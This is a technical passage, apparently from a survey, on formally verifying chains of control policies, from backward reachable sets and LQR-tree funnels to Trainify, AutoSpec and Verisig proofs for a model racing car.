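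Give the disturbance in the example an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.025, so that the old limit is two standard deviations away. Each later step halves the effect of an earlier disturbance, so after four steps the noise in x has a standard deviation of

0.025 × √(1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64) ≈ 0.0288

The worst starting state is x = 0, from which x ends at 1.875 on average. The lower end of the old set, 1.78125, is 3.25 standard deviations below that average, so π₁ ends in [1.78125, 2.03125] with probability of about 0.9994.

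A cruder method keeps the worst-case proof and multiplies by the probability that the disturbance stays within 0.05 at all four steps. This gives only 0.83, because it counts every run in which a disturbance exceeds 0.05 as a failure, even though many of those runs still end in the set. The better figure requires calculating how the noise accumulates, which takes one line for a linear equation but needs a certificate or sampled runs for a neural network.

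A larger S reduces δ, which counts at every handover, but gives π₂ more states to handle.

### The backward procedure

The designer can also work backward from the last subtask. Let C₂ be the set of states from which the verifier has proved that π₂ succeeds. The designer shrinks the target of π₁ from B to B ∩ C₂, verifies π₁ against the smaller target, and repeats the step for any earlier subtask. In the example, the new target is [1.6, 2.5], and π₁ still reaches it.

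This calculation also shows where else π₁ could start. If the equation holds that far out, four steps of π₁ lead into [1.6, 2.5] from every x between −2.9 and 8.5. For the original target, the range is −4.5 to 8.5. From starting states between −4.5 and −2.9, π₁ certainly reaches B but may end too low for π₂.

A backward set has to be an *under-approximation*, a set that fits inside the true one, because it may include only states from which success is certain. An over-approximation would include starting states from which the task fails. A forward set has to be an over-approximation instead, since it must include every state that the system might reach.

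Policy π₁ can now safely hand over to π₂ as soon as it reaches the shrunk target, because π₂ succeeds from every state in it. π₁ therefore no longer has to run for an exact number of steps. The proof for π₁ now depends on π₂, rather than the reverse, so retraining π₂ can change the target of π₁, but the proof for π₂ still holds if π₁ is retrained. As a result, changing the starting set takes little work, while changing the final goal affects every subtask.

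Knowing C₂ also restores much of the modularity lost in the forward procedure. The gently retrained π₁ ended in [1.632, 1.979], which lies inside C₂ = [1.6, 2.5], so π₂ needs no new proof. Recording the largest set from which each policy is verified is therefore useful, even if the current chain requires only a smaller set. Finding the larger set takes more verification, which is wasted on states that no earlier policy reaches.

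### Funnels, from juggling to LQR-trees

The backward procedure is older than neural network verification. Burridge, Rizzi and Koditschek applied it in *Sequential Composition of Dynamically Dexterous Robot Behaviors* (1999) to a robot arm that bats a ball with a flat paddle. The robot had to bring a thrown ball to rest at a chosen place on the other side of a thin horizontal beam. The paddle could pass under the beam and the ball over it, so the robot could not carry the ball across.

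No single controller could do this from every state of the ball. Burridge and colleagues used a collection of controllers, mostly one juggling rule with different settings. Each draws the ball from a wide set of states, its *domain*, into a small goal set. They arranged the controllers so that each goal set lay inside the domain of another controller. Then they worked back from the final goal and assigned each state to the controller nearest that goal among those whose domains contained the state. The combined controller works from any state in any of these domains.

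In their arrangement, the robot follows no stored plan, so if something knocks the ball into a different domain, the controller for that domain takes over. A forward chain of policies trained only from computed end sets may have no suitable policy for such a state.

However, Burridge and colleagues had no formula for the domains and estimated them from experiments and simulation rather than proving them. All but one of the starting states that failed on the real robot also failed in simulation, which they took as a sign that the simulation was conservative. That one exception would refute a worst-case guarantee. Noise also occasionally carried the ball out of regions it was supposed never to leave, although the researchers found the method very robust in practice.

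Tedrake (2009), in *LQR-Trees*, replaced these estimates with computed funnels. The program plans a path to the goal and adds a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard controller that corrects deviations from a path. Let x̄ be the deviation. The calculation of the regulator also produces a function J(x̄, t) that measures the cost of correcting x̄ from time t onwards, and the funnel at time t is the set

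{x̄ : J(x̄, t) ≤ ρ(t)}

The program looks for the largest ρ(t) such that J grows no faster than ρ everywhere on the edge of the funnel, so no run can cross the edge outwards. The program also requires the funnel's end to fit inside the funnel it joins, which is the containment condition again. It checks the inequality over a whole set using *sum-of-squares* programming, which proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares.

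The program starts with a funnel around the goal. It then picks random states outside the existing funnels, plans a path from each to the existing tree, and verifies each new branch from end to beginning. For a torque-limited pendulum with two state variables, it used 146 nodes on average and took about two minutes on a laptop. In one run with 104 nodes, all 1,000 randomly chosen states lay inside the funnels.

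Tedrake limits the strict guarantee to systems with polynomial equations, because the program approximates all others with polynomials. The equations also leave out disturbances. *Funnel Libraries for Real-Time Robust Feedback Motion Planning* (2016) uses funnels that last for a fixed time and allow for uncertainty in the dynamics. Two funnels that meet the containment condition combine into one longer funnel. A planner can assemble new sequences from a library of these funnels.

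The size of each funnel depends on both the controller and the verifier. *Control Design along Trajectories with Sums of Squares Programming* (2012) therefore chooses the controller to make the verified funnel as large as possible, so that fewer funnels are needed to cover the space, and tests the method on a real double pendulum. Training a neural network for a large certified entry set would similarly help whichever policy comes before it. In a later variant of LQR-trees, Reist gave up the formal proof and instead simulated runs from sampled states inside a guessed funnel to look for failures.

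An LQR-tree has to be updated when its goal changes. In Tedrake's example, the pendulum's goal moves by 0.1 radians. The program could recompute every controller and funnel, or it could keep the controllers and shrink the old funnels until they end inside the new goal's funnel. Shrinking them is fast, but it may leave some states outside every funnel. Recomputation is a more serious problem for a walking robot, whose goal is a repeated cycle of steps. *Towards Planning and Control of Hybrid Systems with Limit Cycle* (2017) reports more than six hours of computation for one goal cycle of a simple two-legged walker. A new goal could take another six hours unless the program finds a path that connects it to the old tree. According to *Reactive Gait Composition with Stability* (2023), recomputing LQR-trees while the robot moves through a changing environment is computationally infeasible.

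### Exact backward sets for a sequence of targets

In the examples so far, the backward set belonged to a particular controller. Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *Control Synthesis for Multiple Reach-Avoid Tasks via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, compute the states from which any controller at all could complete the remaining task. The system must visit targets T₁, …, T_N in order before a common deadline, and stay inside a safe set Gᵢ on the way to target Tᵢ. Let Rᵢ be the set of states, each with its time, from which the system can still complete targets i to N whatever the disturbance does within its limits. Write RA(T, G) for the states and times from which a controller can reach T without leaving G. Then

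R_N = RA(T_N, G_N)

Rᵢ = RA(Tᵢ ∩ Rᵢ₊₁, Gᵢ) for i = N − 1, …, 1

Each line restricts a target to the states from which the rest of the task can still be completed. Chen and colleagues prove that R₁ at time zero is exactly the set of feasible starting states, so in theory these restrictions discard no usable state. The controller switches to the next target only when the system is in Tᵢ ∩ Rᵢ₊₁.

In one example, a spacecraft has an hour to dock with another. It must first enter a region from which its camera can inspect the docking site, then come within five metres in each direction at low speed. The inspection region has no speed or time requirement of its own, so the spacecraft could enter it too late, or moving too slowly, to dock before the deadline. The shrunk target excludes those arrivals. The calculation must track time as well as position and speed, because the same position and speed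 may allow the spacecraft to dock in time after ten minutes but not after fifty.

The method solves an equation over a grid of states, which limits it to systems with fewer than six state variables. The four case studies have two to four variables, and each calculation took a few seconds on a graphics card. None of the case studies uses a learned policy. A trained network may fail from states in Rᵢ₊₁ that a better controller could handle, so a designer who relies on the network must shrink the target further, to the states from which that network is verified.

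### Training a network to follow backward sets

Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, bring a neural network into the procedure. They plan a path for a simple car model and compute a chain of sets Λ₀, …, Λ_N around it, working back from the target. With W for the disturbance set, the sets have this property:

for every x in Λₖ there is an allowed action u such that f(x, u) + W ⊆ Λₖ₊₁

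Every state in one set has some action that leads into the next set despite the disturbance. The sets are under-approximations that account for the error from linearizing the car's equations.

They then train a separate small network for each time step to steer the car towards the centre of the next set. The training penalises distance from the centre and adds a penalty if the car would land outside the part of the set that leaves room for the disturbance. They train each network on 70 states and use another 30 to decide when to stop. Of these 100 states, 60 come from near the edge of the set, where steering back is hardest. Training all the networks for one path took seven to nine minutes.

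The property above guarantees that a suitable action exists, but not that the network chooses it. Xu and colleagues state that they have no formal guarantee that it does, and instead test the network with 1,000 simulated runs from each of three starting sets. All the runs succeeded, although the random disturbances were up to three times as large as the limits stated for W. They then derive a 99.9 per cent guarantee using *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that bounds how a new run will compare with past ones. The 99.9 per cent figure is an average over repetitions of the whole experiment. For one fixed network, the PAC formula used earlier gives a slightly weaker result: with 95 per cent confidence, the failure probability is at most 0.3 per cent for runs drawn in the same way.

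Xu and colleagues consider a worst-case proof impractical because reachability tools work poorly with many state variables and long tasks. The chain of sets should remove the problem of task length, since a verifier would only need to show, separately for each step k, that the network leads every state in Λₖ into Λₖ₊₁. This check looks feasible here because the car has three state variables and the networks are small, although some networks might fail it and need more training.

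The experiments also show that a conservative set can exclude starting states from which the car would still succeed. Xu and colleagues enlarged one starting set by 10, 20 and 30 per cent, and all 1,000 runs succeeded at each size. In another test, the car started outside Λ₀. An earlier controller, which solves an optimisation problem at each step, could not find an action that led into Λ₁, but the network still brought the car safely to the target.

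### How much the narrowing saves

In the worked example, the computed set was a quarter as wide as the region. If a system has n independent dimensions with the same ratio, the set's volume is (1/4)ⁿ of the region's. This is 1/16 in two dimensions, 1/4,096 in six and about 1/17,000,000 in twelve, the number of state variables in a common drone model. For a verifier that divides the starting set into small cubes of fixed size, the number of cubes to check would shrink by about the same factor.

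Real systems will seldom achieve such ratios. A policy that guides a drone to a point may leave its heading as uncertain as before, and position and speed usually depend on each other. If only three of the twelve dimensions shrink to a quarter and the rest stay the same, the volume falls to 1/64. The set can also have an irregular shape, and a box drawn around it is larger than the set, which loses part of the reduction.

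Volume is a poor measure of difficulty. In the example, the proof succeeded because the computed set left out the bottom tenth of the region, where π₂ fails. If π₂ had failed at 1.9, the narrower set would not have helped, even though it is a quarter of the width.

None of these works verifies the same learned policies from both the whole region and the narrowed set, so the size of the gain from narrowing is unmeasured. A useful comparison would count the successful proofs in each case, record the computing time and simulate runs from the states that narrowing removes. If the policy fails from those states, narrowing has avoided a real fault. If it succeeds, as Xu and colleagues' network did from its enlarged starting sets, narrowing only compensates for the verifier's loose bounds, and a better verifier might make it unnecessary.

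## Where the regions come from and who checks them

The procedures described so far all start from regions that someone has chosen. A person drew the squares in the nine rooms, and Jothimurugan and colleagues let the user choose the regions for abstract value iteration. A program can instead derive regions from the states where a policy ends up, from failed proofs, or from recorded data. Each source requires its own assumptions, and some of the resulting methods prove nothing about safety.

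### Regions drawn by a designer

Mason, Calinescu and colleagues (2017), in *Assured Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Abstract Policies*, build the whole abstract model by hand. In their main example, a robot collects flags in a building and then goes to a goal area. Cameras watch four doorways, and the mission ends if a camera detects the robot. The abstract model treats each room or hall as one place and tracks the flags collected, which reduces 14,976 concrete states to 448 abstract ones. The robot must reach the goal with probability at least 0.75 and collect more than two flags on average.

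A plan fixes which doorway the robot takes from each abstract state. There are about 4 × 10⁹⁹ possible plans, so the program draws 10,000 at random. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, computes the results of each one by examining every state of the abstract model. Fourteen met both requirements. The user picks one of them, and the training program then removes every action that would take the robot through a doorway the plan rules out. The robot still has to learn where the flags are and which part of each doorway is safest to cross.

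Policies trained under three of these plans matched PRISM's computed probabilities in tests of 10,000 runs. A robot trained under the plan with the most flags had a 0.78 chance of reaching the goal after 100,000 training episodes, while a robot trained without a plan had a 0.72 chance after 20 million.

PRISM's result is a proof about the abstract model, and no step of the method checks that model against the building. Each watched doorway has a strip where the camera sees little, with a detection probability of 0.05 to 0.07, and the model includes only these low values. The figure of 0.78 is consistent with two crossings at 0.05 and two at 0.07:

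0.95² × 0.93² ≈ 0.781

If the cameras are one percentage point better than the designer assumed, the probability of reaching the goal is 0.94² × 0.92² ≈ 0.748, and the robot no longer meets the requirement, but PRISM would still report 0.78. Poor training has a larger effect. A robot that crosses the same doorways in partial view of the cameras reaches the goal with probability 0.60, and one that crosses in full view with probability 0.45.

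Mason and colleagues state that the guarantee requires enough training for the robot to find an optimal policy. It therefore doesn't cover training, when the robot hasn't yet found the hidden strips, although the paper describes the restricted exploration as free of violations. In a second study, a system gives spoken prompts to a person with dementia who is washing their hands, and calls a caregiver if the prompts fail. One plan should have led to a call in 17 per cent of cases, but the trained policy called in 18 per cent. Mason and colleagues attribute the difference to incomplete training. The rate was still below the limit of 20 per cent, but a policy trained from a plan closer to the limit could have exceeded it. They leave correcting a wrong abstract model to future work.

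*Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2024) also takes the rooms as given, but uses learned models of them instead of hand-made ones. Each policy must leave its room in a set direction without entering a bad state.

### Splitting a region by where the policy ends

GARA, a program by Zadem, Mover and Nguyen (2023), in *Goal Space Abstraction in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Reachability Analysis*, finds regions during training. It starts with a few large ones. A high-level policy chooses a region to aim for, and a low-level policy then has k steps to get there. Let Rₖ(G, G′) be the set of states in which the system can be after k steps if it starts in region G and aims for G′. GARA looks for regions such that, for every pair,

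Rₖ(G, G′) ⊆ G′ or Rₖ(G, G′) ∩ G′ = ∅

From any one region, the policy then either always or never ends in the target region. This condition has the same form as the composability condition of Neary and colleagues, but uses the reached set instead of a fixed exit set. For the robot in the doorway that can't reverse, this means that GARA puts the two headings in different regions if the robot reaches the next room only when it faces right.

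To check the condition, GARA trains a second network, the *forward model*, to predict the state k steps ahead. A verification tool called Ai2 then computes a set that contains all the network's predictions for the starting region, and possibly other states. If this set lies partly inside the target, GARA splits the starting region in two and checks each part.

Suppose the policy moves the system one unit to the right, the starting region is [0, 1] and the target is [1.6, 2.6]. The predicted set [1, 2] is only partly inside the target, so GARA halves the region. The left half leads to [1, 1.5], which is entirely outside the target. The right half leads to [1.5, 2] and needs another split. After four rounds, only the states between 0.5625 and 0.625 remain undecided. Halving never produces a boundary at exactly 0.6, so the program has to stop at some minimum size, and a safety proof would have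 to count the undecided piece as failing. In one dimension this is a single small interval, but in six dimensions a slanted boundary that runs right across the region passes through at least a million boxes of width 0.0625.

The test maze for GARA was U-shaped and had four state variables, two for position and two for velocity. Over 20 runs, GARA's success rate came close to that of a version with hand-drawn regions. HIRO, an established method that uses single states as goals instead of regions, didn't learn to solve the maze in the same time.

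GARA starts with only a few large regions, so the target may be too far away for an untrained policy to reach, and GARA can get stuck. *Reconciling Spatial and Temporal Abstractions for Goal Representation* (Zadem, Mover and Nguyen, 2024) describes its successor, STAR, which adds a middle layer that picks an easier state on the way to the chosen region. For deterministic environments with bounded rewards, Zadem and colleagues prove that a policy trained on regions with the reachability property falls short of the best policy by a bounded amount, and that repeated splitting gradually produces such regions. They report that on continuous control tasks STAR learned more efficiently, and that its regions still worked when the dynamics were more complex than the maze's.

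Neither GARA nor STAR guarantees safety. STAR's reward is the negative distance to the goal, with no term for an unsafe set, so a near-optimal policy can still pass through a hazard. The reachability property covers only the state after k steps, not the path taken to it. Ai2's result is correct for the forward model, but that model is only a fit to past runs. STAR splits regions only after the model's mean squared error has stayed small for some time, but the model can still have a large error in a few states. The benefit of the regions is faster learning, because a small number of them leaves less to explore, as *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks* (2024) explains.

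The same splitting rule could still be part of a safety proof, but the verifier would have to compute the reachable sets from the dynamics model at every step and check them against both the unsafe set and the target.

### Splitting a region when a proof fails

*Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) divides the state space into boxes and uses failed proofs to decide where to split them further. It trains the network on the limits of the current box instead of the exact state, so the network chooses the same action everywhere in a box. This makes verification much simpler. For each box, the program looks up the action and uses the dynamics model to compute a larger box that contains every possible next state. It then records a transition to each box that the larger box overlaps. The result is a finite graph that an ordinary model checker can search completely.

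In one example, a car in a valley has to reach the top of a hill. One box covers positions p from 0 to 0.2 and velocities v from 0 to 0.02. If the network chooses a push of 0.001 there, the next position is p + v, which is between 0 and 0.22, and the next velocity is v + 0.001 − 0.0025 cos(3p), which is between −0.0015 and 0.0189. The paper gives the velocity range as −0.0035 to 0.0165, which doesn't follow from its equation and leaves out some velocities the car can reach. This is probably a slip in the text, but the same error in the program would make its proofs invalid.

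If a required property fails, the model checker returns the boxes in which it fails. The program splits those boxes, resumes training and checks again until every property holds. Computer scientists call this loop *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*. Some counterexamples arise only because the computed boxes are too large, but the program splits those boxes too, which adds extra rounds. Halving a box in all n dimensions would produce 2ⁿ new ones, so the program splits only along the dimensions used in the property. For the property that the car eventually passes position 0.45, it splits positions but not velocities. If the failure depends on velocity, further training has to remove it.

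When the loop succeeds, it produces a worst-case proof. The proof assumes a known, deterministic dynamics model, so it doesn't cover disturbances. The loop can't succeed if no policy that assigns one action to each box satisfies the property.

Jin and colleagues tried 16 combinations of network and property on six standard control problems, and their program verified all of them. For conventionally trained networks, the reachability tool Verisig 2.0 verified eight. It doesn't support the property in six of the other eight cases, so these counts overstate the difference, but simulation found real violations in three of those eight.

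Network size hardly affects verification time, because the program only needs the action for each box. When the layers of the car's network grew from 16 to 200 neurons, the time per round rose from 26.8 to 29.1 seconds, while Verisig's time rose from 46 seconds to more than an hour. Verification time depends on the dynamics and the number of boxes, and one round took 54 minutes for a cart that balances a pole. Trainify verifies one policy for a whole task, but the same loop could verify a single passage between two regions, which would need boxes only for the states reachable during that passage.

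A program can respond to a counterexample without splitting a cell. In *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Ageing-Aware Control of Li-ion Battery Systems* (2025), the program uses a finite model built from data to find starting states from which a reach-avoid task fails, and then refines the controller. It generally can't compute all the real states that correspond to a failing abstract state, so it takes examples from the starting states it has already sampled. *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems* (2025) describes a program that learns how the states of a small model correspond to those of the real system. When it finds a counterexample, it adds it to the data and learns again, and it splits cells only if it can't find a valid correspondence.

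### Changing the task

Sometimes the task itself is at fault, for example because a target region includes places that no policy can reach. AutoSpec, the program by Ambadkar and colleagues that removed the trap from the middle region of the nine rooms, rewrites the SpectRL specification and its abstract graph. It trains a policy for each edge and estimates its success probability from sampled runs. If the estimate is below a user-set threshold, AutoSpec tries the following repairs in order until one raises the estimate above it. The first two belong to a single step, so the paper describes four repairs.

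| Repair | Change | Success rate in a test of this repair |
|---|---|---|
| ReachRefine | Keeps only the part of the target region that runs have reached | 15% → 85% |
| AvoidRefine | Adds the area around failed runs to the unsafe set | 30% → 75% |
| AddRefine | Adds a region halfway along successful runs and splits the edge in two | 20% → 90% |
| PastRefine | Keeps only the side of the starting region from which runs succeed | 40% → 80% |
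| OrRefine | Adds a route through another existing region | 0% before; the new route made success possible |

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run that satisfies the refined specification also satisfies the original one. For most of the repairs, this is because a run that reaches a smaller target has also reached the larger one, and a run that avoids a larger unsafe set has also avoided the smaller one. A policy is therefore at least as likely to satisfy the original specification as the refined one, so a certificate for the refined specification is also valid for the original.

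The theorem doesn't show that the refined task is achievable, because a specification that no run could satisfy would meet the same condition. AutoSpec relies on sampled runs to find a useful change, and its approximations can leave a fault in place. ReachRefine, for instance, draws the smallest convex shape around the states that runs have reached. If a trap lies between two groups of these states, it stays in the region.

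If PastRefine shrinks the region where the whole task starts, no earlier policy can steer the robot away from the bad states it excludes. A higher success rate from the remaining states would then overstate how well the robot does from the original starting set.

The largest test used a floor of 100 rooms where the robot could choose between routes at two points. Adding AutoSpec to DiRL, the training program introduced earlier, raised the success rate from near zero to about 60 per cent. On floors with random walls and target regions, the combination succeeded about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for DiRL alone, and the average computing time rose from 240 to 390 seconds. Ambadkar and colleagues deliberately set a high threshold of 99 per cent for each edge so that improvements would show. The success rates are products of edge estimates, each from 1,000 runs, so they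 are not proved lower bounds.

AutoSpec failed with another training program, LSTS, which spreads training over all the edges at once. Three regions late in the route had a success rate of zero, so AutoSpec had no successful runs to work from. Three of the repairs (ReachRefine, AddRefine and PastRefine) need examples of success, so they can't fix an edge that no policy has ever completed, which is where a designer most needs help.

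### Games built from data

Trainify requires the equations of motion. Sağlam, Nazeri and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Data-Driven Policy Synthesis via Game Abstractions*, replace them with recorded steps, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. They assume that the next state is f(x, u) + w, where f is unknown and the noise w lies between known limits l and h. They also assume a known *Lipschitz constant* L, which limits how fast f can change: if two states are a distance d apart, the same action gives values of f at most Ld apart. For one action, every recorded step from xᵢ to xᵢ⁺ then limits f at all other states x:

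maxᵢ (xᵢ⁺ − L|xᵢ − x|) − h ≤ f(x) ≤ minᵢ (xᵢ⁺ + L|xᵢ − x|) − l

In the previous section's worked example, f(x) = 1 + x/2, the noise is at most 0.05 either way, and L = 0.5. Suppose one recorded step goes from 0.5 to 1.28. Then f(0.5) must lie between 1.23 and 1.33, and f(0.6) between 1.18 and 1.38. A second step, from 0.7 to 1.36, narrows the range for f(0.6) to between 1.26 and 1.38, which contains the true value of 1.3.

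The bounds are correct only if L is large enough. If an engineer set L to 0.1 in this example, the same two steps would place f(1) between 1.28 and 1.38, although the true value is 1.5. A proof based on that range would be wrong. An L that is too large is safe but makes the ranges wider.

The program divides the state space into a grid of cells and uses these ranges to compute two sets of cells for each cell and action. The upper set contains every cell the action might lead to. The lower set contains only cells that the system has some chance of reaching from every state in the starting cell. If the controller takes the action from that cell infinitely often, the system will reach each cell in the lower set with probability one.

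These sets define a game. The controller chooses an action, and an opponent, which represents the noise and the gaps in the data, chooses the next cell from the upper set. The opponent cannot avoid the cells in the lower set forever. Without this rule, if a robot moved forward on half its attempts and otherwise stayed put, the opponent could keep it in place forever and the controller would never win. The program computes the cells from which the controller wins whatever the opponent does. From those cells, the real system achieves its objective with probability one if the assumptions about f and the noise hold.

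This guarantee requires only bounds on the noise, whereas the certificates of Žikelić and colleagues require the noise distribution. However, it doesn't limit how long the robot may take to reach its target, so there are no step limits Tᵢ to add up along a chain of subtasks. The controller is a table with one action per cell rather than a trained network.

The lower sets require a fine grid. In the worked example, the noise can reach a range of width 0.1 − w/2 from every state in a starting cell of width w. Another cell of the same width fits inside this range only if w is at most about 0.067. With wider cells, the lower sets stay empty however much data the engineer collects. Less noise requires an even finer grid.

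New data can only shrink the upper sets and enlarge the lower ones, so a cell from which the controller wins remains winning. In the forward procedure, by contrast, retraining one policy can invalidate every later proof. Because winning cells remain winning, Sağlam and colleagues can also update the solution instead of solving the whole game again. They tested the method on a robot moving in two dimensions, which had to return repeatedly to a goal area while avoiding obstacles. As data arrived from five unexplored rooms in turn, each update took 12 to 19 seconds, compared with 79 to 173 seconds for a full recalculation.

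The number of cells still multiplies with every added dimension, and Sağlam and colleagues acknowledge that the method therefore doesn't scale well. They propose solving the problem for a few dimensions at a time and combining the solutions, but leave this to future work.

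## Worst-case proofs for chains of neural network policies

A trained network is harder to verify than a table with one action per cell, because the network's action changes with the exact state and the verifier has to bound it over a whole set of states at every decision. *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021) does this for a chain of networks that steer a model racing car through any sequence of bends and straights. Most other worst-case proofs for trained networks cover a single policy from start to finish, but that research has made the calculation faster and produced ways to continue when a proof fails.

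### Bounding the network's action

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which computes the lowest and highest possible value of each neuron in turn. It is fast, but it loses the connection between the state and the action. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and the next state is

x′ = x − max(0, x)

The true next states are [−1, 0]. Interval arithmetic bounds the action max(0, x) by [0, 1] and subtracts that range from [−1, 1], which gives [−2, 1], three times the true width. The result is too wide because it allows x = −1 with an action of 1, although the policy's action at x = −1 is 0.

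Linear bounds keep the connection. The function max(0, x), called a ReLU, is a common building block of neural networks, and on [−1, 1] it lies between two parallel lines:

x/2 ≤ max(0, x) ≤ x/2 + 1/2

With these bounds, x′ lies between x/2 − 1/2 and x/2, so it lies in [−1, 0.5]. This range is half as wide as the interval result but still wider than the true set. Splitting the starting set at zero makes the result exact, because the ReLU is a straight line on each side.

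CROWN, a widely used verification method, extends the idea to a whole network. For a given box of states, it finds matrices W and W̄ and vectors b and b̄ such that

Wx + b ≤ π(x) ≤ W̄x + b̄

for every x in the box. It starts from the output and works back through the layers. Shen and Chou explain why this usually gives tighter bounds than working forward: a forward calculation fixes the approximation at each layer without regard to the layers that follow, and the errors accumulate.

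### Following the motion between decisions

A real vehicle moves continuously between decisions, so the verifier also has to enclose the solutions of a differential equation. It usually does this with a *Taylor model*, a polynomial plus an interval guaranteed to contain the polynomial's error.

Take dx/dt = −x, with a starting value x₀ between 0 and 1, over a tenth of a second. A first approximation to the solution is x₀(1 − τ), where τ is the time elapsed. The verifier guesses that the error lies in [−0.01, 0.01], substitutes the approximation and the guess into the equation, and integrates. The resulting error lies in [−0.001, 0.006]. Because this interval fits inside the guess, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that it contains the true error. If it hadn't fitted, the verifier would have tried a larger guess. At the end of the step, the state is

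x = 0.9x₀ + [−0.001, 0.006]

This expression covers the exact answer, which is about 0.905x₀. It also records how the end state depends on the starting state, whereas a box would store only the two extremes. With several state variables, this limits the wrapping effect, because the verifier doesn't have to enclose a tilted set in an upright box after every step.

The two calculations have to alternate. At each decision, the verifier bounds the network's action, then holds the action constant and follows the motion until the next decision. Some tools turn the set into a box whenever they pass it to the network, which discards the dependencies the Taylor model had preserved. Shen and Chou avoid this by requiring CROWN's upper and lower bounds to have the same slope. These bounds then form a Taylor model of degree one. For example, the ReLU above becomes x/2 + [0, 1/2]. The verifier can therefore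 represent the set as a Taylor model in both calculations.

### One network and one corner

In 2019, Ivanov and colleagues verified a racing car controlled by a single network, with no subtasks. The car started anywhere in a 20-centimetre-wide range in the middle of a hallway, drove for seven seconds and turned one right-angled corner. The proof had to show that it never came within 0.3 metres of a wall. The car made ten steering decisions a second, so the set of possible states had to be passed through the network about 70 times.

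They used Verisig, which rewrites the network as differential equations so that another program, Flow\*, can analyse the network and car together using Taylor models. This works only for networks with smooth activation functions, not for ReLUs. To keep the error small, they split the starting range into pieces of 0.5 centimetres or less and verified each separately. For networks that received 21 laser rays, each piece took between one and two and a half hours on average. Seven of the twelve networks passed. Verification of four others did not finish within the set limits, and one crashed the tool.

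The car's real sensor has 1,081 rays. With 41 rays, the proof for one of two networks was nearly complete, but two of its 100 pieces were still running after 24 hours. With 61 rays, neither network passed.

Rays are slow to verify because the verifier has to compute which wall each one hits. If the car's exact position is uncertain, the same ray may hit different walls, and the verifier must analyse each possibility separately, so the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of rays. Rays almost parallel to a wall also magnify uncertainty in the car's heading. A ray that meets a wall 0.75 metres away is about 4.3 metres long at 80 degrees from the perpendicular and 4.8 metres long at 81 degrees, so a one-degree uncertainty in heading becomes about half a metre of uncertainty in the network's input.

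The training algorithm had a large effect on both the proofs and the driving. Two of the six networks trained with DDPG, an older algorithm, passed verification, compared with five of the six trained with its successor, TD3. In the real hallway with its reflective surfaces uncovered, every TD3 network completed nine runs out of ten. Among the DDPG networks, passing verification did not mean better driving. One of the two that passed completed no runs and the other completed two, while one that failed completed eight. The proofs assumed a sensor without faults caused by reflections, so they did not guarantee safety in these runs.

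Ivanov, Alur and colleagues suggested using the regular structure of the hallways to avoid verifying long runs as a whole. Two years later, Ivanov and Alur did so with other colleagues.

### Any sequence of track segments

The 2021 study builds tracks from five kinds of segment: a straight, right and left bends of 90 degrees, and right and left bends of 120 degrees. Each segment is 1.5 metres wide. The car has four state variables (two for position, one for heading and one for speed) and again receives readings from 21 laser rays.

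For each kind of segment q, the proof uses an entry set Pre_q and an exit set Post_q, and has to establish two conditions:

- From every state in Pre_q, the car reaches Post_q without touching a wall and without leaving the segment anywhere else.
- Every state in Post_q, expressed in the coordinates of the next segment, lies in Pre_q′, whichever kind q′ comes next.

The second is the containment condition for all 25 ordered pairs of segment kinds. The proof therefore covers every track, of any length, built from the five kinds of segment.

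Any segment may follow any other, so all five share one entry set. A program inferred this set from simulated runs. It recorded states from which the car crashed and pairs of states in which the first led to the second, then looked for the smallest boxes consistent with both. If a box contained the first state of a pair, the next box had to contain the second. The resulting entry set is a box 8 centimetres across and 24 centimetres long, with headings that vary by about a third of a degree. It contains only the car's top speed, 2.4 metres per second, so the proof apparently doesn't cover a car still accelerating from a standstill.

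A box inferred from samples is a guess until Verisig has checked it. Ivanov and colleagues enlarged the boxes slightly to allow for the verifier's error, then proved that each segment leads from the whole entry set to its exit set. They did not use the set computed for one segment as the start of the next, but the guessed box gave them much of the same benefit because it is fitted to where the policies actually end. The box works as a shared region because the reward trained the policies to leave most segments near the middle of the track. If each policy had left the car in a different place, a shared box would have had to cover most of the track's width.

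Two steering networks, each with two layers of 64 neurons, are enough for all five segments. One handles 90-degree bends and straights, and the other handles 120-degree bends. For left bends, the program mirrors the laser readings and the steering command. Smaller networks estimate from the laser readings which kind of segment the car is in. These estimates can be wrong because the laser reaches only five metres, so a distant sharp bend produces the same readings as a straight. The proof still holds in those cases because it covers the whole controller, including any decisions made by the wrong steering network.

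A straight may have any length above a minimum, so a proof over a fixed number of steps can't cover every straight. Ivanov and colleagues instead found a set of sideways positions and headings such that a car starting in the set returns to it after a fixed number of steps, moving forward and staying within the allowed limits along the way. The same proof can then be applied again until the straight ends.

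The bends took far longer to verify:

| Segment | Pieces of the entry set | Average hours per piece | Total processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° right | 1,000 | 5.80 | 5,800 |
| 90° left | 1,000 | 7.08 | 7,080 |
| 120° right | 1,000 | 12.22 | 12,220 |
| 120° left | 1,000 | 11.41 | 11,410 |
| Straight | 21 | 0.89 | 19 |

The total is about 36,500 processor hours, or 19 days on the 80-core machine if every core were busy throughout. The networks accounted for only about 5 per cent of the time on bends. Some pieces split into more than 70 cases, depending on which walls the rays might hit, and took over 60 hours.

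Much of this computation comes from the handover. The car makes a decision every tenth of a second and travels 24 centimetres in that time, so it may already be that far into a segment when the controller first reacts to it. The entry set must include all these positions. In a simplified version, where the switch happens exactly at the boundary, 20 pieces per bend were enough and the four bends needed only about 208 processor hours in total. The uncertainty about the car's position at the handover thus made the proof take about 175 times as much computation.

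The amount of verification doesn't depend on the length of the track, so a lap of a hundred segments requires no more than a lap of five. When a proof failed, the researchers changed the reward or the initial regions, retrained and tried again. They needed three or four attempts. They also trained single networks of up to 256 neurons per layer on one example track, and none completed a lap safely. They acknowledge that a larger network or a different reward might have succeeded.

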